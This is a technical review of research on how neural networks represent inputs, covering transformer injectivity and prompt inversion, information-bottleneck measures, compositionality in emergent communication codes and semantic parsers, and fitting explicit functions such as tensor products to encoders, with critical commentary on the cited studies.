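A function is injective if no two inputs share an output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers that read from left to right are almost surely injective. This means that if the initial parameters are random and training takes any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one, no two different prompts up to the model's maximum length produce the same vector at their last token.

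The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's parameters. The usual components of a transformer make this function real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in. For example, if a model with a single parameter θ gave two prompts the vectors θ and θ², the vectors would be equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1.

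Nikolaou and colleagues show that the distance is not zero everywhere by constructing one parameter setting that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ before the last token, for instance, an attention head can copy information from the first place where they differ. Random initial parameters therefore avoid a collision with probability one. Training does not create collisions either, because a gradient step can distort the parameter space but almost never collapses a region with volume into a set with zero volume. The result extends from one pair to all prompts up to a maximum length because there are finitely many of them.

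The theorem assumes exact real numbers and analytic activation functions such as GELU, which excludes ReLU. Collisions are easy to construct by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately and lists common practices that it does not cover, such as clipping large gradients and computing updates at low precision.

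Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also searched for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared the last-token vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion per model. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, and none of them collided.

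These searches cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but they suggest that collisions in ordinary use are very unlikely. The growing distances do not show that deeper layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss traced a similar rise in Llama 3 and Qwen models to vectors becoming longer, and found roughly the same separation across layers after correcting for length. The corrected separation also showed no systematic trend while a small GPT-2 was trained from scratch. Rounding each number in the vectors to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers.

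Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from their vectors. Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token, using gradients to choose promising ones, until one produces the observed vector, then repeats this for each later token. In a test on GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. In principle, the vector at the last position should be enough on its own, but the researchers leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

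The mapping is invertible only when the inputs are sequences of tokens, which occupy isolated points in the space of possible inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that a transformer's components are not invertible as functions of arbitrary vectors, since normalisation, for example, maps many vectors to the same result. Even for token sequences, a probe or a later layer may be unable to recover the sequence.

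### Exact information and limited resolution

Nikolaou and colleagues call transformers "lossless", while Conklin and colleagues describe training as lossy compression. The two claims are compatible because they refer to different quantities. Suppose four equally likely inputs have the one-dimensional vectors 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01. All four vectors are distinct, so knowing the exact vector gives 2 bits of information about the input. If the vectors are grouped into bins of width 0.5 starting at 0, then 0 and 0.01 share a bin, as do 1 and 1.01, so knowing the bin gives only 1 bit.

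Suppose that earlier in training the vectors were at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, each in its own bin, so the estimate was 2 bits. Training has since halved the estimate without mapping any two inputs to the same vector. If the output depends only on whether an input belongs to the lower or the upper pair, the estimate of I(Y;Z) is 1 bit both before and after. In the information plane, this looks like the predicted compression phase.

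Soft entropy also has a limited resolution, set by its temperature and reference points, so the fall that Conklin and colleagues measure must be a fall at this resolution. If a model is injective, the text alone determines how much exact information its vectors contain, as with a perfect probe. Measured exactly, both coordinates of the information plane would then stay constant throughout training, and there would be no fitting phase or compression phase. The "forgetting" in their paper's title means that vectors have moved closer together, not that the text can no longer be recovered from them.

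An estimate with limited resolution can still be informative, because large differences between vectors are presumably easier for later layers to use than tiny ones. But the model may use differences smaller than the estimator can resolve. For example, a later neuron that computes tanh(500(z − 0.005)) turns the vectors 0 and 0.01 into about −0.99 and 0.99, so a difference lost in binning can determine the model's output. Saxe and colleagues raised the same objection to binning, which adds noise that isn't present in the network. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the chosen resolution predicts generalisation, since this doesn't follow from either theory.

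### How valid is the 2026 bound?

Conklin and colleagues summarise a model's position in the information plane by its optimality:

optimality = expressivity / complexity = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z).

The paper uses the line I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z) as the bound on compression. Computing the true frontier requires the probabilities of inputs and outputs, and the paper's numerical method stopped converging for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. The line is generally looser than the true frontier, as the paper states in a footnote.

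How much looser depends on how predictable the output is. Suppose the output matches the verb in the Ann and Bob sentences 89% of the time. A representation that records exactly the verb has a complexity of 1 bit and an expressivity of 0.5 bits, so its optimality is 0.5, even though it contains everything relevant and nothing else. If it instead records the wrong verb 11% of the time, its complexity falls to 0.5 bits and its expressivity to 0.29, so its optimality rises to 0.57. Both representations lie on the true frontier, and no representation of these sentences can have an optimality above 0.61. Losing useful information can therefore raise optimality, and an optimality below 1 does not prove that a model stores anything irrelevant.

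An appendix to the 2026 paper assumes that the frontier follows the line until Z contains all the information X has about Y. But Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that the frontier curves unless the input fully determines the output, and the preceding text rarely determines the next token. Conklin and colleagues point out that the models stay far below the level at which the line should end. The highest token complexity they found is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit with 100 reference points. Where the line ends is therefore unimportant for their comparison, but its slope could still be wrong.

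The line may also not be a bound for the quantities Conklin and colleagues measure. The data processing inequality requires Z to depend on Y only through X. This is true if X is the whole text up to the current token, because the model computes the vector from that text, and it remains true after soft entropy has blurred the vectors. But whole contexts rarely repeat, so they cut X to the last one to four tokens, and Y to the same number of following tokens. The vector still depends on earlier tokens that X leaves out.

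For example, suppose a dataset contains only "Ann lost her" and "Bob lost his", equally often, and the vector for "lost" records the subject. The vector then determines the next word, so its expressivity is 1 bit. If X is only the current token, it is always "lost" and has no entropy, so the complexity is zero. The point lies above the supposed bound, and optimality is 1 divided by 0. If X includes the subject, complexity is also 1 bit and the inequality holds. Longer labels do not always solve the problem, because a topic or a plural subject can lie further back than four tokens.

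Sparse data can also push the ratio towards 1. If every input label and every output label in a sample occurred only once, each label would correspond to a single vector. The average conditional entropy would then be the same for both sets of labels, so the estimates of I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) would be equal and optimality would be 1 for any model, even an untrained one. Long token sequences are much closer to this situation than single tokens, which could explain part of the higher optimality that Conklin and colleagues report for longer contexts.

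Some of their estimates for four-token sequences lie above the line. They attribute this to sparse samples and to the models being close to the bound, which is plausible. But when X is cut to four tokens, the true value could also lie above the line, because the vector may contain information about the following text from tokens before those four.

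## Small networks trained for the purpose

The information bottleneck and the injectivity theorem leave open whether the measured structure of a mapping affects generalisation. Small networks are convenient for testing this because researchers can choose every training example, hold back particular combinations and train the same design many times. Conklin and Smith have run two such studies. In the first, pairs of networks developed a code made of letters, which are discrete and so need no binning. In the second, Conklin and Smith measured the vectors of small transformers as they learned to interpret sentences.

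### A code for two networks

In a reconstruction game, a sender network receives a meaning and produces a message, a short string of symbols. A receiver network gets only the message and has to reconstruct the meaning. The symbols mean nothing at first, so the two networks can succeed only by developing a shared code during training. Researchers can then test the code on meanings left out of training.

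In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) ran this game with meanings made of two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, each with 4 to 100 values. Both networks were recurrent, meaning they process a sequence one symbol at a time. The networks were trained on 90% of the possible meanings and tested on the rest, so a pair trained on blue triangles and red circles might have to communicate about a blue circle.

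With enough possible meanings, accuracy on new ones was nearly perfect. Accuracy also depended on how varied the combinations of values were. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of meanings at 10,000 but raised the number of values per attribute from 100 to 140 and then to 200, each value occurred with a smaller share of the others. Test accuracy fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then to 22.8%.

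### Topographic similarity and positional disentanglement

Researchers have mostly measured how compositional such codes are with topographic similarity, which applies similarity analysis to strings. The distance between two meanings is the number of attributes in which they differ, and the distance between two messages is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these distances across all pairs.

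Chaabouni and colleagues added positional disentanglement, which is high if each position in the message gives information about only one attribute:

posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

L is the message length, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and a₁ and a₂ are the attributes that position j is most and second most informative about. A companion measure uses how often each symbol occurs and ignores its position, which suits codes with free word order.

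The sentences about Ann and Bob can serve as meanings here, with subject and verb as the attributes. The swapped code gives each of Bob's two sentences the other's message.

| | Regular code | Swapped code |
|---|---|---|
| Ann sings | aa | aa |
| Ann runs | ab | ab |
| Bob sings | ba | bb |
| Bob runs | bb | ba |
| Topographic similarity | 1 | −0.5 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.5 |

In the swapped code, the first letter still identifies the subject, but the second letter alone gives no information about the subject or the verb. Both measures therefore distinguish the codes.

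Chaabouni and colleagues expected codes that generalise better to score higher on three measures of compositionality, but found almost no relationship. They tested 141 combinations of input size and message format, and test accuracy correlated significantly with any of these measures in only four. Among codes with over 98% accuracy in one setting, positional disentanglement ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. Codes with high positional disentanglement did usually generalise well: 90% of those scoring above 0.5 exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with 11% of codes with a topographic similarity above 0.5. They concluded that a code can generalise without being compositional.

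### Four kinds of variation

Conklin and Smith (2023), in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, object that these measures detect regularity, which is not the same as compositionality. Human languages are compositional but irregular. English has synonyms and homonyms, Basque allows several word orders, and "went" merges action and tense, which "walked" expresses separately. A code with similar irregularities would score poorly even if the meaning of each message followed from its parts.

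They therefore measured four kinds of variation separately. All four start from the probability of each letter in each position, given a particular word in a particular role, such as "Ann" as the subject. With n letters available, the synonymy of a word is

synonymy(w) = minₚ H(letter in p | w) / log n,

where the minimum picks out the position p in which the word's letter is most predictable. Homonymy reverses the direction and uses the entropy of the word given the letter. For word-order freedom, Conklin and Smith average the entropies over all the words in a role r, which gives a profile Fᵣ(p) across positions:

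freedom(r) = minₚ Fᵣ(p) / log n.

Freedom is low if, for example, every subject fixes the letter in the same position. Entanglement compares the profiles of two roles and is close to 1 if they match:

entanglement(r, r′) = 1 − maxₚ |Fᵣ(p) − Fᵣ′(p)| / maxₚ (Fᵣ(p), Fᵣ′(p)).

Averages over words, letters and roles then give one score per measure for the whole code.

The meanings were sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, each chosen from 25 words, which gives 15,625 combinations. Each message had up to six letters from an alphabet of 26. Conklin and Smith used 60% of the combinations for training, 10% for validation and 10% for a random test. The other 20% was an out-of-distribution test, chosen so that its word combinations were as unlike the training data as possible. They trained networks with hidden layers of 250, 500 and 800 units, 20 times each. For comparison, they scored a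 perfectly regular code and a random one.

| | Regular | Small | Medium | Large | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random test | | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.5% | |
| Accuracy, out of distribution | | 72.9% | 82.1% | 81.3% | |
| Synonymy | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Homonymy | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Word-order freedom | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Entanglement | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
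| Topographic similarity | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The small networks' codes lie well between the two extremes. Their topographic similarity is 0.21, about a third of the achievable maximum, since even the perfectly regular code reaches only 0.62. The out-of-distribution accuracies are somewhat inflated, because each was taken from the point in training where it was highest.

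Conklin and Smith examined the network with the freest word order among the 20 small networks and found evidence that its code has structure. Its messages still tended to encode the verb at the start, the subject in the middle and the object at the end, although individual words departed from this pattern.

### A link that fades during training

Conklin and Smith followed the 20 small networks throughout training, because a correlation measured only at the end might miss a benefit of regularity for generalisation. They fitted a regression to each window of 100 epochs (passes through the training data), with a separate baseline and trend for every network. In the early windows, lower variation was associated with higher out-of-distribution accuracy, but the relationship later faded. The same pattern held for topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, and for accuracy on the random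 test.

Conklin and Smith conclude that a code has to become regular enough to generalise, after which extra regularity makes little difference. This would explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who looked at finished codes, found no correlation. But accuracy and regularity both rise early in training, so almost anything that improves with training would correlate with accuracy in those windows, and the separate trends may not fully correct for this. Comparing the 20 networks at a single epoch avoids the problem. At epoch 100, networks with less entangled codes were clearly more accurate, but at epoch 500 they were not. This is better evidence, though each comparison has only 20 data points.

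The early link might also come from the receiver. Chaabouni and colleagues trained new receivers on finished codes and found that the receivers learned more compositional codes faster, with correlations of up to 0.87 for receivers of the original size in their main setting. A regular code could therefore raise accuracy early on because the receiver learns it sooner, even if an irregular code would eventually do as well. Conklin accepts that this may contribute but points out that the code in the game changes while the receiver is learning it.

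No network came close to a regular code. The lowest average variation in any run was 0.43, so the experiment can't show whether regularity would matter again if variation were near zero.

### Larger networks and more variation

Larger networks developed more variable codes. Across the 60 runs, network size had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with each kind of variation, but no significant correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy. Conklin and Smith compare the link between size and variation with research on people, in which limited memory seems to make learners regularise a language.

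In the first ten epochs, average variation peaked at about 0.76 for all three network sizes. By the time the networks reached their best out-of-distribution accuracy, it had fallen by 0.25 in the small networks, 0.20 in the medium ones and only 0.08 in the large ones. Limited capacity may explain why variation fell more in the smaller networks, but if the larger networks reached their best accuracy earlier, they also had less time to become regular.

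Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, had already suggested why capacity might matter. With five shapes and five colours, a network that gives every combination its own signal has to store 25 signals, while one that encodes shape and colour separately needs only ten. The separate code requires 6-bit messages instead of 5-bit ones. A network with little memory but room for longer messages should therefore tend to learn the separate code.

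In an experiment by Resnick and colleagues, a sender had to encode six concepts with ten values each as a string of 19 to 25 bits. Distinguishing the million combinations takes at least 20 bits, and a code with separate bits for each concept needs 24. Networks with more parameters could encode the concepts in fewer bits, which is possible only if concepts share bits. The researchers measured this sharing by residual entropy, the fraction of uncertainty about a concept that remains once the bits assigned to it are known, under the best possible assignment of bits to concepts.

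They also expected the largest networks to memorise the training data and fail on new combinations. This happened only occasionally, as with one network of 971,400 parameters that got all the training examples right and all the validation examples wrong. Most large networks generalised. Both studies found that greater capacity permits less regular codes, but neither found that it reliably harms generalisation.

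### Does generalisation prove compositionality?

Conklin and Smith call the codes "straightforwardly compositional", mainly because the codes generalise. They argue that an arbitrary code gives no basis for communicating a new meaning, so a code that succeeds must build messages from parts. This rules out a random code, but they assume part of what is in dispute. If success on new combinations proves compositionality, no experiment could find a non-compositional code that generalises, yet Chaabouni and colleagues reported such codes.

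Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, used the same test more cautiously, as a requirement that any compositional code should meet, though other codes may meet it too. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) likewise separates systematic behaviour from systematic representations.

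The four measures don't distinguish harmful irregularity from harmless variation. In the swapped code, the message for "Bob runs" can't be inferred from the other three messages. Yet the code scores 0.5 for synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom, which would be unremarkable in Conklin and Smith's results. Its entanglement is 0, although its second letter depends on the subject and verb together. Knowing only the subject or only the verb doesn't narrow down that letter, so the measure counts the position as encoding neither.

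Tests that disturb the messages are more informative. Chaabouni and colleagues examined two codes that gave over 99% accuracy on new meanings. In the first, which had a positional disentanglement of 0.70, they kept the symbols in one position and shuffled the others between messages. The receiver could identify one attribute 89% of the time from the third position alone, and the other attribute 68% of the time from the second position alone. The remaining position helped resolve ambiguous cases. This looks like a compositional code with some irregularity, as Conklin and Smith would expect.

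The second code had a positional disentanglement of 0.05. The receiver could identify either attribute from a single position no more than 8% of the time, and shuffling just one position reduced accuracy to 31% or less for each attribute. This code must follow some rule, since it extends to new meanings, but it is hard to describe as having separate parts for separate attributes plus a few synonyms.

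A definition of compositionality that does not refer to test accuracy would help. Resnick and colleagues call a language compositional if its grammar has fewer rules and intermediate symbols than the language has strings. Their language has a million strings, and its grammar has 67 rules and intermediate symbols. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, in *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*, propose a quantitative definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

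Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, argue that testing on a random 10% of combinations is too easy for compositionality to make a difference. They used pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 as meanings and let 0 appear in only three training examples. Chaabouni and colleagues' design scored 91% on ordinary new pairs but 0% on new pairs containing 0. A modified design with a different attention mechanism averaged 42% on the pairs containing 0, and none of its runs generalised well without a high score for positional disentanglement or topographic similarity. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient.

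Their evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of the code, because the network's design affects both the code and the network's ability to use it. When they gave the original receiver a perfectly regular code they had written by hand, it still scored only 44% on pairs containing 0. They also acknowledge that a network may need more than a few examples to learn a symbol at all.

How well a code works also depends on what the receiver must compute from it. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) replaced the sender with handwritten codes and found that a non-compositional code sometimes worked better. Auersperger and Pecina explain that if the task is an arbitrary transformation of the input and the code has already applied it, the receiver only has to copy. They add that ordinary language is unlikely to be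 like this, since the same concepts recur in many situations and matter for many tasks.

### Two tests of semantic parsing

In 2024, Conklin and Smith moved from studying letters to studying vectors. They trained transformers from scratch to do semantic parsing, which translates sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. Each transformer had a two-layer encoder, which turned the sentence into vectors of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, and a one-layer decoder, which produced the output from those vectors. They measured only the encoder, dividing each dimension into equal bins.

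Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023) created the *SLOG* dataset to test new sentence structures, which only 3 of the 21 categories in COGS do. SLOG has 17 categories with 1,000 test sentences each. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, Li and colleagues sorted them into four groups. Six categories change how deeply phrases are nested, four move modifiers to new positions, one changes which part of a relative clause is missing, and six contain wh-questions. In a test of moved modifiers, for example, a network that has seen "Ann saw the dog on the mat" may have to parse "The dog on the mat saw Ann".

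The other dataset, CFQ, comes from Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. One of its film questions asks which art director of a certain film was the parent of a certain person. As *-CFQ* (2020) explains, a set of rules generates every example, so the researchers know which rules (atoms) and which combinations of rules (compounds) each question uses. They choose training and test sets that have similar atoms but compounds that differ as much as possible, a method called maximum compound divergence. Conklin and Smith adapted this method for their study of letter codes.

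This kind of split isolates new combinations well. Across the splits that Keysers and colleagues tried, differences in compounds accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for 11–22%. Conklin and Smith used the hardest of the published splits, with about 100,000 training questions.

Conklin and Smith's networks did badly out of distribution. The medium-sized ones ended with an average accuracy of 27.8% on SLOG and 7.6% on CFQ, so the results describe differences among networks that mostly fail the test. Higher accuracy is possible on SLOG. In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, Wei (2026) reports 67.3% for a different kind of network and 70.8% for a parser with hand-written rules.

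### Words first, then context

Conklin and Smith divide training into two phases. They describe these phases for the medium-sized network on CFQ, and networks of other sizes go through the same phases at different times.

The first phase lasts about 1,000 steps, and training accuracy reaches its ceiling by the end of it. Regularity and disentanglement rise for tokens and parts of speech, so the vectors for the same word move closer together and those for different words move apart. Both measures fall for bigrams over the same period. The network learns to separate words before it learns to separate the contexts of each word.

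To find out whether training favours this structure, Conklin and Smith compared 100 medium-sized networks on SLOG at each step. Between steps 200 and 600, networks with more regular and more disentangled tokens tended to have a lower training loss. The correlation was strongest for the disentanglement of parts of speech, at −0.71. They suggest that the training objective selects for such structure. But some networks learn faster than others, and at any given step these will have both lower loss and more structure. Comparing networks at the same loss instead of the same step would show whether structure has an effect of its own.

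In the second phase, which lasts for the rest of training, the trend reverses: bigram regularity rises and token regularity falls, because each word's vectors split into clusters for its different contexts. The entropy of all the vectors also declines slowly. Conklin and Smith call this compression, although the networks still use their bins very evenly, with a final normalised entropy of about 0.95. This differs from the two phases of the information bottleneck, because information about the input, at least about bigrams, grows late in training.

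The networks' accuracy on the out-of-distribution test begins to rise only about 10,000 steps after their training accuracy reaches its ceiling. The delay resembles structural grokking, in which small transformers begin to apply a grammatical rule to new sentences long after they have fitted the training set.

Wider transformers generalised better on both datasets. Their token representations were less regular and less disentangled, but their bigram representations were more disentangled. As with the letter codes, larger networks tied each word less closely to a single form. In the transformers, however, this extra variation came with better generalisation.

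### Which runs generalise best

The most direct evidence on generalisation comes from ten medium-sized networks trained on CFQ, which differed only in their random starting points. At the end of training, networks with higher bigram disentanglement tended to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy (r = 0.65, p = 0.04), as did those with higher bigram regularity (r = 0.61, p = 0.06). Conklin and Smith plausibly suggest that, because CFQ's test questions put known words in new contexts, they should be easier for a decoder to interpret if each context of a word has its own compact region.

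Ten runs are too few to establish this. The usual 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.91, and the interval for the second includes zero. The two results also aren't separate evidence, because regularity and disentanglement are nearly the same quantity with different weights and divisors.

Selection is another concern, because Conklin and Smith say they report the values with the clearest effect on performance, and they mention no correction for the number of comparisons. For each dataset and width, they had ten quantities to compare with accuracy: the overall entropy, and three measures for each of three kinds of label. Ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time by chance. These tests are not independent, so the true figure is different.

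The ten networks also differed little in accuracy. The published margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points around an average of 7.6%. A correlation among networks that all get more than nine questions in ten wrong may not hold among networks that succeed. To support the claim in the paper's abstract that the measures "can predict which models will generalise best", researchers would need to choose a measure in advance and test it on new networks.

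### The explanation by noise

Conklin and Smith explain the second phase as a response to noise. They argue that once the loss is close to its minimum, updates to the network no longer follow a consistent direction and act like small random disturbances. The loss stays low only if the network's vectors tolerate these disturbances, so training gradually makes the mapping more robust, and a robust mapping generalises better.

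They use the same idea to explain why wider networks compress more. In Morse code, an operator has to tell apart only two signals at a time, which is easier on a noisy line than telling apart 26 letters, but messages are longer. A wider network likewise has more dimensions, so it can use fewer distinct values in each and still keep its inputs apart. On this account, lower entropy per dimension doesn't mean the network stores less overall.

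Conklin and Smith inferred this explanation and did not measure or vary the noise in the updates. They borrowed the description of late training from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, who studied much smaller classifiers, and found it consistent with their measures, which stop correlating with the loss at about the same time. The correlation could equally disappear because the loss has almost stopped varying between networks. Saxe and colleagues found that classifiers compress just as much without random sampling of examples, which also counts against noise as a general cause of compression.

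Lower entropy does not guarantee robustness either. Suppose the range of one coordinate is divided into ten bins, with half its values in the first bin and half in the last. Its entropy is 1 bit, and a small disturbance will not turn one value into the other. The entropy is also about 1 bit if a few outliers set the range and nearly all the other values are split evenly just either side of the border between the fifth and sixth bins, but then a slight disturbance can carry a value across the border. Morse code is robust because its two signals are far apart, and the entropy of the bins does not measure that distance.

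One direct test would be to add noise to the vectors at successive stages of training and record how often the output changes. Another would be to train networks with different amounts of noise in their updates and check whether compression and out-of-distribution accuracy change together. Without such tests, the growth of bigram structure explains the late gain at least as well, because it occurs in the same period and provides what CFQ's test questions require, whether or not noise causes that growth.

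## Fitting an explicit function to an encoder

Entropy-based measures show how much a word and its neighbours narrow down a vector, but not how an encoder combines them. Several groups have therefore fitted a simple, explicit rule to the vectors of a trained network and measured how much of the mapping it reproduces. A fitted rule also predicts a vector for every new combination of known parts, so researchers can test it on cases like "Bob runs".

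### Homomorphisms and tree reconstruction error

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves how things combine. Mapping a combination gives the same result as mapping the parts and then combining them. Doubling preserves addition, since twice 3 + 4 equals twice 3 plus twice 4. Squaring does not, because 7² is 49 while 3² + 4² is 25. For an encoder f and a phrase x with parts a and b, the condition is

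f(x) = f(a) ∗ f(b),

where ∗ is a single operation on vectors that applies to every phrase. Many linguists define compositional meaning this way, following Richard Montague.

Trained encoders rarely meet the condition exactly, so Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed measuring how far they fall short. The researcher supplies a tree for each input, showing its parts and how they are grouped, and chooses an operation and a distance δ. An optimiser then looks for the part vectors whose combinations come closest to the encoder's own vectors. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error:

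TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the tree for input xᵢ and f̂(dᵢ) is the vector built from its parts.

If the operation is addition and error is measured as straight-line distance, the additive square for Ann and Bob has an error of 0. The swapped square has an error of 0.5, half the length of a side, and no choice of part vectors can lower it. But an operation that can also multiply coordinates reduces this error to 0. Andreas proves more generally that if every input has its own tree, some operation fits perfectly, because the operation can be a lookup table with an answer for each combination. The researcher therefore has to restrict the operation in advance, and the error measures compositionality only relative to that restriction.

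Andreas checked the measure against human judgement, using vectors for words and two-word phrases trained on 250 million words of news text. Adding the word vectors worked best for phrases such as "application form" and "polo shirt", and "lip service" and "nest egg" were among the phrases it reproduced worst. Across noun compounds, the error correlated at −0.34 with people's ratings of how compositional each phrase was, which is in the expected direction but fairly weak.

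A useless encoder can also have a low error. One that gives every input the same vector has zero error, since any rule can reproduce a constant. This complicated Andreas's test of generalisation, in which 100 pairs of networks developed codes for describing two objects, with a third of the possible combinations held out of training. Codes with lower error had a smaller gap between training and test reward (r = 0.50), but they also tended to earn less reward overall (r = 0.57), largely because some senders had learned trivial codes, such as always sending the same message. Nor was a low error necessary for generalisation, since two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned almost the same test reward (0.61 and 0.59).

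*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) adds a control by dividing the error for the real attributes by the error for randomly assigned ones. A ratio near 1 means that the real attributes explain the vectors no better than chance. Andreas also found that in small image classifiers, the error and the measured information about the input rose and later fell together (r = 0.70), and considers this consistent with compression producing compositional representations. But the error also falls when all the vectors move closer together, whatever rule they follow, so a similar control would help here. The classifiers' vectors also came from tanh, which Saxe and colleagues showed can create apparent compression.

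For language models, the part vectors can come from the model itself. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) runs a phrase and its two parts through the model separately, then fits a function that predicts the phrase's vector from those of its parts. This is closer to the original definition of a homomorphism, because the part vectors are no longer optimised to improve the fit.

### Tensor products

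Representing a sentence as the sum of its words' vectors loses word order, so "Ann saw Bob" and "Bob saw Ann" have the same vector. Tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990, avoid this by using one vector for each word, called the filler, and another for its place in the structure, called the role. The outer product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a matrix. The sentence's representation is the sum of these matrices, Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

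Suppose Ann is (1, 2), Bob is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out. Each matrix appears below as its two rows.

| | Ann saw Bob | Bob saw Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ⊗ its role | (1, 0), (2, 0) | (3, 0), (1, 0) |
| Object ⊗ its role | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| Sum | (4, 3), (3, 1) | (4, 1), (3, 2) |

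The sums differ, and each word can be recovered from them. Multiplying the first sentence's matrix by (1, −1) gives its subject, because that vector's dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The result is (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is Ann. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives the object, (3, 1), which is Bob. This step, called unbinding, recovers each word exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

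McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether trained networks encode sequences in this form without being built to. They chose a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left. They then trained a small model to approximate the encoder's vectors as closely as possible by learning filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear transformation. The transformation is needed because the encoder may use different axes from the matrix and fewer dimensions.

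### The substitution test

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the fit had captured what the network uses, which a small distance between fitted and real vectors does not show. They passed the fitted vectors to the network's original decoder, with no further training, and counted how often it still produced the right output. They called this the substitution accuracy.

A fit's distance from the encoder's vectors may not predict its substitution accuracy. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted tensor products to a recurrent network that reverses sequences. The fit explained only 83% of the variance in the network's vectors, but the decoder got every sequence right when given the fitted vectors, so the missing 17% did not matter for the task. In a harder test on a copying network, a fit that explained 90% of the variance reached only 82%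 substitution accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on sequences of up to six digits. In one of their tasks, interleaving, the network takes digits alternately from the left and right ends. The substitution accuracies depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Roles from the left | Roles from the right | Roles from both ends | Same role for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
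| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

Roles that count from both ends include the other position roles as special cases, so their high scores are partly due to flexibility and are less informative than the other schemes' failures. Positions counted from the right cannot describe a network that repeats a sequence, and positions counted from the left cannot describe one that reverses it. A bag of words, which gives every digit the same role, described the sorting network almost as well as any other scheme, so that network had apparently discarded the original order, which sorting does not depend on. McCoy and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them.

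Bags of words also closely approximated four sentence encoders of the time, including InferSent and Skip-thought. For InferSent, the error was 0.19 with a bag of words and 0.16 with positions in a syntax tree, on a scale where random vectors give 1. More controlled tests showed some structure. For example, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know" if the encoder counts word positions from the left, but not if it counts them from the right. On such analogies, a bag of words fit the encoders worst of the schemes tested. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the encoders combine a bag of words with incomplete information about structure, but add that they may have tried the wrong roles or that the encoders may not use tensor products at all.

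### Learning the roles

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, showed that a poor fit can be misleading. They studied a recurrent network on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions (here, two left turns and a jump). The network got 98.5% of test commands right, but the six hand-written role schemes fitted its vectors badly. The best scheme, which defines a word's role by its two neighbours, had a substitution accuracy of 44%, and none of the others exceeded 11%. From these results alone, a researcher would probably have concluded that the network had no compositional representation.

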